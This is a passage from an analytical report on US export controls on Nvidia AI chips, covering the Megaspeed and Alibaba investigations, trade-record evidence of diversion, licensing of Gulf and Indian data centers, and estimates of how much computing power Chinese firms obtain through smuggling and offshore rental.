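Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia, and the companies' dealings look more like rental than smuggling. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar prepayments connected to computing rentals.

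BIS could argue that Speedmatrix bought the servers on Alibaba's behalf if those payments covered most of their cost, and if Alibaba reserved the chips for their useful life and bore the loss if they stood idle. On that reading, the headquarters test would have applied to the original delivery. Alibaba denies wrongdoing and says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

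### What the authorities and companies say

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations, after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments disclosed this on 16 November 2026 in a joint statement that announced no charges, which The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) summarizes.

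A week later BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Apex, to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for any license. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason as a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, a much lower standard than proof that diversion took place. The seven companies include a Thai subsidiary but none with an Indonesian address, although one listed under Malaysia has an Indonesian type of company name.

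Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, over possible false declarations in server purchases. It says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS officials carried out a voluntary check there with Alice Huang present. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded they had too little evidence to show she had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and returned her passport. She then left Singapore, which has barred her from returning.

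Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed after the US blacklisting, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, and police say the server maker Supermicro has cooperated only to a limited extent. The police have asked the US authorities for help with Supermicro since July 2025 and received little. In its joint statement, Washington stressed cooperation with Singapore on the June inspection, so the two governments give rather different impressions of how well they have worked together.

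Malaysia's trade ministry and customs department are checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported chips. The ministry said it had never cleared the company and that any official visits to the data centers were routine. The permit did not become compulsory until July 2025, so a Malaysian case over a server that left the country early that year would probably have to be based on a false customs declaration.

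Megaspeed calls its business legitimate and lawful. It says it cooperated with the US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. A full count could clear the company of physically diverting chips if the firm publishes serial numbers and lets outsiders check them, but it would not settle the question about the headquarters test.

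Nvidia defended the sales in October 2025. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Nvidia had carried out due diligence, found no evidence of illegal diversion and regarded Megaspeed as a Singaporean company. By then Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's "no sell" list for about four months. Nvidia may have stopped selling as a precaution while still believing the earlier sales were lawful, but its public defense was more reassuring than its own sales policy.

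Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 and returned on 23 November. His relationship with Alice Huang matters to the export case only if it affected how Nvidia vetted or supplied Megaspeed. The Information asserts in a headline that their ties enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. That figure is over 50% higher than the imports in the customs data, and no authority has publicly established that all those chips went to China.

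Megaspeed's landlords are cutting ties with it before any verdict. DayOne, which hopes to list its shares in the United States, began telling lenders on 24 November 2026 that it would end its 18-megawatt lease with Megaspeed, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Bain Capital's data-center business had already removed Megaspeed as a tenant in Malaysia.

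### What C4ADS found in trade records

In September 2026, C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, published a study of how Nvidia chips reach China. C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registries, and described three pathways.

One channel for restricted chips runs through Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defense industry. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, usually as part of much larger contracts with suppliers that had no evident credentials. In a second channel, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. A third relies on opaque corporate ownership, as with Megaspeed, whose ultimate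 owners may have ties to China, according to C4ADS.

The evidence for the three differs in kind. The Chinese purchasing records are the strongest because they come from buyers and identify the chips. The trade records show a route. The Megaspeed findings concern who may own an importer. The $4.6 billion figure comes from press reports, so it does not independently confirm the earlier count, and C4ADS does not show that $4.6 billion worth of chips reached China.

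A trade record typically lists the exporter, the importer, a description of the goods and their declared value. A record of restricted Nvidia chips going from Malaysia to Hong Kong is good evidence that someone declared such a shipment, but it can't confirm what was in the box or who finally used it. Trade records also rarely make it possible to follow one machine across two borders. In earlier work for the New York Times, which included a review of more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that imported Nvidia servers from Taiwan and shipped out "similar" hardware, but without serial numbers, nobody can be sure that these were the same machines.

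*China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner, traced Nvidia A100 chips from a Mumbai company to several importers in Malaysia in 2024. It could not identify the original supplier or find the Chinese buyer, although it had the company's name and an address in Chengdu's high-tech zone.

C4ADS believes its totals almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. It must be right, since a careful smuggler would describe the goods as something else. At Megaspeed's average price of $34,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would amount to about 400 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of at least 290,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, roughly 700 times as many. The C4ADS records are therefore useful for identifying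 routes and intermediaries, but of almost no use for estimating the total.

Trade records show even less about server rentals. When a Malaysian operator imports servers for a Chinese tenant, the customs entry looks the same as it would if the tenant were a Malaysian bank, and no later shipment identifies the tenant.

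## The Gulf states and India as hosts

Servers bound for Saudi Arabia leave more of a record, at least in Washington, than those bound for India. Since 2023, suppliers have had to apply to BIS for a license to ship them to Saudi Arabia, and BIS can ask who will use the servers before approving the export. Shipments to India have in practice needed no such license, nor did those to Malaysia until November 2026. The Gulf states and India both plan gigawatt-scale data centers, and comparing them helps show what Washington learns about tenants by requiring a license.

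### G42's break with China

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to get licenses for some customers in the Middle East. In November the new chip rule made this a general requirement for countries in Group D:4, which then included the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS's stated policy was to presume approval for buyers without a Chinese parent, but it was slow to issue licenses. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials were holding back large orders while they reviewed the security risks of Gulf data centers.

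US officials worried most about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had invested in Chinese companies and used Huawei equipment. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. A month later the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. G42 denied the allegations against it. In February 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including a stake in ByteDance.

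G42's break with China was less complete than it appeared. Bloomberg later reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over G42's China-focused fund. Selling its shares in ByteDance also would not have stopped G42 from renting servers to the company.

Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement worked out with both governments. Microsoft says it covers security, export rules and checks on customers. The text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it bars Chinese tenants or only requires G42 to identify them.

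### The May 2025 agreements and the licenses

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes its core as Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centers. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies building there. Saudi Arabia launched a state-backed AI company, Humain, the same week, and Nvidia promised it a first shipment of 18,000 GB300 chips.

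The licenses themselves came months later, and American operators got theirs first. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (the generation before the H100) in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration, and that the Commerce Department had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September. On 19 November the department approved up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent in other chips, for each of G42 and Humain, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

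Microsoft's license looks larger than G42's because it is counted in A100s, while G42's is counted in GB300s. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Recipient | Approved | Chips as announced | Equivalent in A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Before 2025 | 21,500 A100 equivalents | 21,500 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | September 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents | 60,400 |
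| G42 | November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 280,000 |
| Humain | November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents | 280,000 |

G42's license also allowed more computing power than the diffusion rule's basic cap for the whole country, which was 790 million TPP over three years. A GB300 scores highest in 4-bit arithmetic, at about 60,000 TPP, so the license's 35,000 chips come to about 2.1 billion.

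The six-month delay in the licenses seems to have been about money as much as security. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first approvals came after the UAE had made firm plans for matching investments in the United States. When Washington licenses chips deal by deal, it can ask for anything in exchange, and limits on Chinese tenants are only one possible demand.

Announcements since then have described plans more than deliveries. In October 2026, almost a year after its license, Humain said it would add up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. The first would be Blackwells in the fourth quarter of that year, and the newer Vera Rubin systems would follow in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed US customer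 will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, or about 60%.

Humain's figures also give a rough scale for the rest:

84 megawatts ÷ 27,000 chips ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip

At that rate, the Abu Dhabi campus could hold about 1.6 million chips, and G42's 35,000 would fill 2% of it. Qatar is following the same path and, like Saudi Arabia, needs licenses. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), Nvidia and its partners plan to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030, which would leave up to 300,000 for Qatar.

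### The UAE's list of approved companies

In July 2026 BIS largely switched from negotiating individual deals with the UAE to approving companies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country from Group D:4 to A:5, a group of closer US partners. BIS's reasons included the UAE's help in the American campaign against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The UAE had sought this access for years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026).

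Membership of A:5 would normally end the license requirement for advanced chips. BIS kept it for the UAE but exempted the recipients on a published list:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense, but not state-owned companies.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Any other company in the UAE must still get a license or ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor.

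Under their exemption, G42 and Core42 must apply again if they do not "become U.S. companies" by April 2027, but BIS did not explain what that would involve. Until that deadline, the rule does not limit how many chips they may receive, whereas the November 2025 license capped the number at 35,000.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism of the UAE's new status inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. It might if approval depends on strict private commitments, but the published rule does not limit whom G42 may rent to. The exemption requires "all end users" to be on the list, but on the accepted reading a tenant is not an end user because it never receives the chips. Between July and November 2026, G42 could therefore have taken delivery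 of any number of chips without a license and leased them to a Chinese company without breaking the rule's text, provided the tenant's work had no military-intelligence or weapons purpose.

That changed on 19 November, though BIS did not have to amend the list. Under the July rule, approval does not override the EAR's controls on particular end uses, which now include a control on data centers that serve restricted customers. A supplier that knows G42 will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to ByteDance now needs a license, regardless of approved status.

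### What the conditions are, and who checks them

The Commerce Department made the November 2025 licenses conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it has not published. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS would monitor compliance and was "engaging" with the companies about the requirements, which suggests that some details were still open on the day of the approval. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) discussed publicizing the requirements as part of a clearer roadmap for Gulf exports.

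| Safeguard | What is public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security and reporting | That G42 and Humain must meet requirements, but not what they are | BIS |
| Limits on Chinese customers | None for G42 or Humain; Microsoft mentions customer checks in its agreement with G42 | Microsoft and G42, in the first place |
| American operators on site | A Commerce Department announcement of May 2025; not mentioned in the license statement | The operators |
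| Who may receive chips in the UAE | The full list, since July 2026 | Suppliers, then BIS |

BIS usually keeps export licenses secret because they contain business information, but it could have published the general terms of the Gulf licenses. In January 2026 it published the terms for H200 sales to China, which require the exporter to list certain remote users in advance. If the Gulf licenses contain a similar requirement, disclosing it would do little harm and would answer the most obvious criticism of them.

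BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities. The officer can visit a site and count servers, but needs the operator's customer records to find out who is logged in. Tan cites reviews by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that checks on hardware alone already stretched BIS. Companies may do more of the checking. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts with more attention to end-use checks.

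American operators are probably the strongest safeguard. Microsoft has to answer to US courts for what it does in Abu Dhabi, and it has far more to lose than a company like Aolani. Before November 2026, American cloud companies could rent to Chinese tenants too, so an American operator does not rule out a Chinese tenant, but it makes one much easier for Washington to find.

There is no good public evidence of a large Chinese lease in the Gulf comparable to ByteDance's in Malaysia, and no documented case of a Gulf operator turning a Chinese customer away. Tan mentions at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries, but places none of them in the Gulf. Alibaba and Huawei have cloud businesses in the region, but the headquarters test restricts their access to new advanced chips. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause'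 Has Limits* lists the UAE among the places where a Chinese-owned recipient needs a license.

In October 2023 the Financial Times described American worries about King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, which was buying at least 3,000 H100s. Its researchers had built an Arabic language model, AceGPT, with a university and a research institute in Shenzhen. The report did not establish that the Chinese partners in this academic collaboration had used the H100s. In January 2025 Reuters cited one unnamed source who listed the UAE, with Malaysia and Singapore, among the countries from which organized smugglers had sent AI chips to China. If the source is right, the license requirement did not keep every chip in the Gulf. But both reports date from before the large licenses, so they are not evidence of how G42 or Humain has behaved since.

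### India's legal position

BIS moved India into Group A:5 on 3 August 2018 as the group's 37th member, citing its defense partnership with the United States and its entry into three of the four international export control regimes (Federal Register, 2018). The current country list, BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, still places India in A:5 and in none of the D groups. The UAE is now in A:5 as well, but BIS wrote an exception to keep the license requirement for the UAE and has never written one for India.

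| Period | Independent Indian operator | Indian subsidiary of a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to mid-May 2025 | No license | License |
| Mid-May 2025 to 18 November 2026 | License on paper under the diffusion rule, which BIS did not enforce | License |
| Since 19 November 2026 | No license because of the destination; license if the supplier knows the data center will serve restricted customers above the threshold | License |

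The November 2026 rule imposed a license requirement on Malaysia and four other countries but not on India. The Secretary of Commerce can add any country to the list, including India, without a new law, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

The diffusion rule would have treated India much worse. BIS put it in the second tier even though it belongs to Country Group A:5, so Indian operators without special approval would have shared the basic three-year quota of about 50,000 H100s. American cloud companies could have avoided the quota by using their own worldwide approvals.

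### India's build-out

The companies with the largest plans in India could have coped with the quota. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale AI center in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India by 2029. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, is building data centers in Jamnagar. Bloomberg reported a planned capacity of 3 gigawatts there, about twice that of all India's data centers in 2025.

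The quota would have constrained Yotta, a smaller Indian operator. In February 2026 it announced a cluster of more than 20,000 B300s, the chip inside the GB300, for about $2 billion. At 60,000 TPP each, the chips total 1.2 billion TPP, 1.5 times India's basic cap.

The Indian government's program, the IndiaAI Mission, began in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years and a target of 10,000 chips. By late 2025, the government counted about 38,000. Private operators own them, and the state subsidizes their use by Indian start-ups, universities and public bodies. The chips are a mix of models, many slower than an H100. If they had all been H100s delivered after 2024, they would have used about three quarters of the basic cap.

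Users of the program pay around 65 rupees (75 US cents) an hour for a chip. That is less than half the $1.60 that Aolani's planned Blackwells would cost in hardware alone. A Chinese developer would find the price attractive, but the government decides who gets the subsidy, so the developer would need a convincing Indian front to benefit.

There is no good evidence that Chinese companies rent advanced chips in India, either from this program or from private operators. US law did not stop them from doing so before November 2026, and politics was probably a greater obstacle. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in June 2020, after a deadly border clash, and has since screened Chinese investment closely. ByteDance would take a large risk by putting a seven-year training cluster in a country that had already banned its main product. But reporters have looked much harder at Malaysia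 and Singapore than at India, so a modest lease through a local intermediary could easily have escaped notice.

### Servers from Mumbai to Russia

In India, the documented problem is the re-export of servers. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drug company, had sent 1,111 Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August of that year. The servers were PowerEdge XE9680s, which are designed to hold eight AI chips from Nvidia or another maker, so the shipments contained up to 8,888 chips. The price of roughly $270,000 per server is consistent with a full set of Nvidia H100s. Trade records showed that the servers had reached India from Malaysia.

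Russia is in Country Group D:5, like China, so the last leg, to Russia, needed a US license that BIS would almost certainly have refused. The exports were apparently legal in India, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral sanctions, but they were smuggling under US law.

The earlier leg shows more clearly the weakness of not requiring a license for exports to a host country. A distributor in Malaysia could send H100 servers to India without a license unless it knew they were going on to Russia. A BIS official reviewing an application would probably have asked why a maker of medicines needed more than a thousand AI servers. The distributor was supposed to ask the same question, but it stood to profit from the sale.

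Smaller flows have crossed India too, as C4ADS and All Eyes on Wagner found.

### What a license adds

Suppose two independent operators, one in Riyadh and one in Mumbai, each order 10,000 GB300s. Neither has a Chinese customer at the time. Six months after delivery, both lease half of their chips to a Shenzhen company.

The supplier had to apply for a license in Riyadh. BIS could have asked for a list of expected customers, banned Chinese tenants above a certain size and required a report twice a year. If the operator then hid a lease to such a tenant, it would breach terms it had accepted, and BIS could refuse its next order. Chips go out of date quickly, so the operator would keep needing new ones, and the threat of refusal would deter it for years.

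In Mumbai, the supplier had to satisfy itself that the buyer had no Chinese parent and planned no forbidden end use. It did so and shipped the servers, which ended its obligations. Before November 2026, the later lease broke no US rule. It would now, because an operator that starts serving restricted customers on this scale after delivery needs its own license. The supplier would still not be in violation because, according to Morrison Foerster, its duty depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. Regulators would learn of the lease only if the Indian operator came forward or someone else reported it.

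So a licensed host gives Washington much more leverage, but the Gulf record does not show how well Washington has used it. The terms that matter most for offshore rental are secret, if they exist, and the known delays had a lot to do with investment. The UAE's list also weakens that leverage, because BIS cannot hold up an application from a company that needs no license for its next 10,000 chips. BIS can still take G42 off the list or let its approval lapse in April 2027, but either penalty would be much blunter and awkward to impose on a military partner with $1 trillion invested in the United States.

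India has no such agreement to lose, but its operators depend just as heavily on American chips. The Commerce Secretary could require licenses for chip exports to the whole country, or BIS could blacklist a single operator. Either step would depend on someone first discovering that an Indian data center had a Chinese customer.

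## How much computing power reaches restricted customers

The best estimates put the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad at about a million H100s' worth, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. Published counts come from think tanks and research firms, and they miss any Chinese tenant that nobody has discovered. BIS does not appear to have published a count, and its enforcement staff only began to map offshore rental in August 2026, according to Stanciuc. Cloud providers could supply much of the missing data, but they don't publish it, and King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, is not aware of them sharing it with the US government.

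### What to count

Offshore rental is most naturally measured as a stock, meaning all the computing power that restricted customers rent on a given date. Smuggled chips in China are a separate stock. Both stocks differ from the amount added in a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Mistaking the cumulative total of 660,000 for a yearly rate would overstate the 2025 figure by more than a third.

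Researchers usually convert chips into H100 equivalents, or H100e, by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The choice of unit can change which of two totals is larger. The table compares Nvidia's legal sales of its weaker H20 chip to China with all the chips smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025.

| Unit | Legal H20 sales | Smuggled chips |
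|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 470,000 |
| Dollars | almost $18 billion | about $12 billion |
| H100e | 220,000 | 660,000 |

Legal H20 sales were larger in chips and dollars, but smuggling brought in three times as much computing power. Comparisons in H100e can mislead, because the H20 has fast memory and is arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests, as ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out. The number of H20s comes from ChinaTalk's article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the other H20 and smuggling figures come from Epoch AI, except for the $12 billion. The $12 billion is a rough conversion using the price per H100e in the largest alleged smuggling case, which involved $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers.

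TPP, the measure used in the EAR, gives yet another set of ratios. A B300 has 3.8 times the TPP of an H100, but researchers count it as only about 2.5 H100e. Just 200 B300s therefore reach BIS's November 2026 threshold, and researchers would record them as about 500 H100e even though they have the TPP of 760 H100s.

Megawatts are a poor measure of computing power because the amount per megawatt depends on the chip. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, an entry in its directory of AI data centers, implies about 680 H100 equivalents per megawatt for a hall full of H100s and 1,300 for a hall full of B300s. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, which would be about 1 million H100s or 780,000 B300s. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this to "up to 1.5 million" chips. That would allow only one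 kilowatt per chip, less than an H100 uses once its share of the server's power is included.

Smuggled chips' share of China's computing power also depends on what the total includes. Epoch AI puts the share at roughly a third, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about a sixth. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling is lower, and its total also includes all the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

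### Ways of estimating it

The most direct method is to add up reported leases. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in the Japanese deal, INF Tech's 2,304 chips in Indonesia and the roughly 300 servers in the hard-drive case come to about 46,000 H100e. Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance would triple that to 136,000. In March, The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) described ByteDance as already assembling the cluster, but by late November lenders had frozen Aolani's loan.

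A tally of reported leases misses those that stay out of the news. ChinaTalk tried to correct for this by adding a multiplier for undiscovered projects. The multiplier is mostly judgment, since nobody knows what share of leases reporters find. ChinaTalk also gave each known project a range of possible sizes and ran the calculation many times with random values. The largest uncertainty came from a ByteDance cluster in Johor with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers how much of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

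King estimated an upper limit on what Chinese companies could be using by starting from total chip sales. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and then removing what the leading US developers use leaves 11 million. After adjusting for smaller buyers, King arrived at about 9 million H100e that anyone could rent. King considers the amount Chinese companies are likely using to be far lower.

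Chip makers' accounts are another starting point. If Nvidia sells more chips in a region than the region's data centers can hold, some of the chips must be elsewhere. But the accounts group sales by billing address, which is often in Singapore, rather than by where the chips go.

The comparison works better for deliveries to a small market. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points to OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centers had only a few hundred. That is suspicious, though servers waiting in a warehouse use no power. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) makes the same comparison worldwide and finds that suppliers consistently ship many more AI chips than data centers outside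 China report installing. Some of that gap must be chips in storage, in transit or in data centers that SemiAnalysis has not found.

Satellite images can show how much computing power a site could hold. Epoch AI examined the cooling equipment at DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor and combined it with company disclosures and the dates when new chips became available. It put the campus's capacity at 50 megawatts at the end of 2024, 240 in January 2026 and 473 in October 2026, enough for the equivalent of 584,000 H100 chips. More than half of the October capacity is in four buildings that still looked unfinished in April. Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to complete and another three to reach full power. It also had to guess which chips were inside, and it lists their owner as unknown. The main weakness of the method is that satellite images don't show who rents the space.

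Customs records are useful for estimating chip smuggling but almost useless for estimating rental. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 94,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price and is over 200 times the value of the diverted shipments that C4ADS identified individually.

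Such mismatches can arise from differences in how countries record trade. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, and that China reports 75 times as much server trade with Taiwan as Taiwan does. If China treats Malaysian goods the same way, a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong would appear as an import from Malaysia in Chinese records and an export to Hong Kong in Malaysian ones. Part of the gap Epoch AI reports could therefore be lawful trade in ordinary servers.

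Nanos and colleagues use prices to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. Goods on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for a general-purpose server. On this basis they find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026. The prices are good evidence that many of the units were AI servers, but they don't show whether the exporter had a license. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 licensed H200s have entered mainland China. These chips would be worth around $1.4 billion at the price of the servers that went from Mumbai to Russia.

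Chinese companies' spending abroad is the hardest evidence to convert into a number of chips. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal works out to $80,000 per chip, while Indosat paid about $43,000 per chip for hardware alone. At those rates, $1 billion could pay for 12,500 chips or about 23,000. Leases also run for years, and overseas budgets cover much besides AI. Tan, who writes for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, cites more than $21 billion of American investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but does not estimate how much of it serves Chinese customers.

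### The published estimates

Two other Washington think tanks have produced totals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated smuggling in 2024 by extrapolating from known cases. The Institute for Progress counted all the computing power available to China, including rented chips, according to a ServerNews summary based on the South China Morning Post. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts first appeared in Patel and colleagues' *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026) and comes from a commercial model that tracks the production and destination of AI chips.

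| Source | What it counts | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | Chips smuggled during 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues, November 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Not given |
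| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | Rental abroad, including in the United States | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000–1.8 million |
| King, May 2026 | Rental abroad, including in the United States | About 670,000 H100e | 670,000–9 million |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Remote access to foreign clouds | 1 million H100e, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 | Not reported |

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is the most carefully documented. It combines two calculations. The first adds up alleged diversions, which total 282,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by their likely sales, giving 700,000. The first calculation depends heavily on how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, so each chip in a confirmed case stands for four, but it would stand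 for ten if only a tenth came to light.

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions. The Megaspeed case involves about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in a late-2025 audit. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, though Nvidia has not published a count. If Nvidia is right, the total for alleged diversions falls from 282,000 H100e to 171,000. Epoch AI's median estimate would fall by less, because its model already allowed for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips had reached China.

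SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts converts to between 1 and 2 million H100e, depending on the mix of chips. It looks much higher than Epoch AI's figure but is almost a year more recent. If smuggling had continued at Epoch AI's 2025 rate, the total would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by mid-November 2026. SemiAnalysis's figure covers chips that ended up in China, so it excludes offshore rental. It also excludes the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

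SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data, so outsiders can check only the public part. At Indosat's price, the $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026 would buy about 256,000 Blackwell chips, which would need roughly 490 megawatts. The trade statistics therefore support about a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and private sources. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-exports from the United States.

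The agreement among the rental estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. King cites ChinaTalk's figure as support, and the Institute for Progress may have drawn on the same work. The institute's estimate of one million is also no higher than ChinaTalk's from the spring, even though the Nusajaya campus alone may have added 300,000 H100e in between. If Chinese tenants took much of that capacity, one million was probably too low by October.

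ChinaTalk also separately estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs to train its models and serve their users. The result was about 2.8 million H100e, almost identical to the newsletter's count of chips. This agreement gives some support to the total, though both figures could be wrong in the same direction. It doesn't test the rental share, because a model needs the same amount of computing whether its chips are in Johor or Beijing.

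### A worked estimate for Southeast Asia

Public figures are good enough for a rough check. Take Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand in October 2026, and count only chips that are running and that a restricted customer rents:

rented H100e = AI capacity in megawatts × share leased to restricted customers × H100e per megawatt

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| AI capacity in operation | 800 megawatts | 2,000 megawatts |
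| Share leased to restricted customers | 40% | 70% |
| H100e per megawatt | 680 | 1,300 |
| Rented computing power | 220,000 H100e | 1.8 million H100e |

Capacity is the least certain input, because published figures mix running data centers with plans. Fortune (2025) put Johor's capacity at over 1,500 megawatts in 2024, but DayOne, one of the state's main developers, had only 120 megawatts in operation there at the end of that year. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, in the Chinese magazine Caijing (2026), gives more than 2,300 megawatts for Johor, but that figure covers signed contracts. SemiAnalysis (2025) counted about 3,000 megawatts under construction across Malaysia. None of these figures separates AI chips from ordinary servers.

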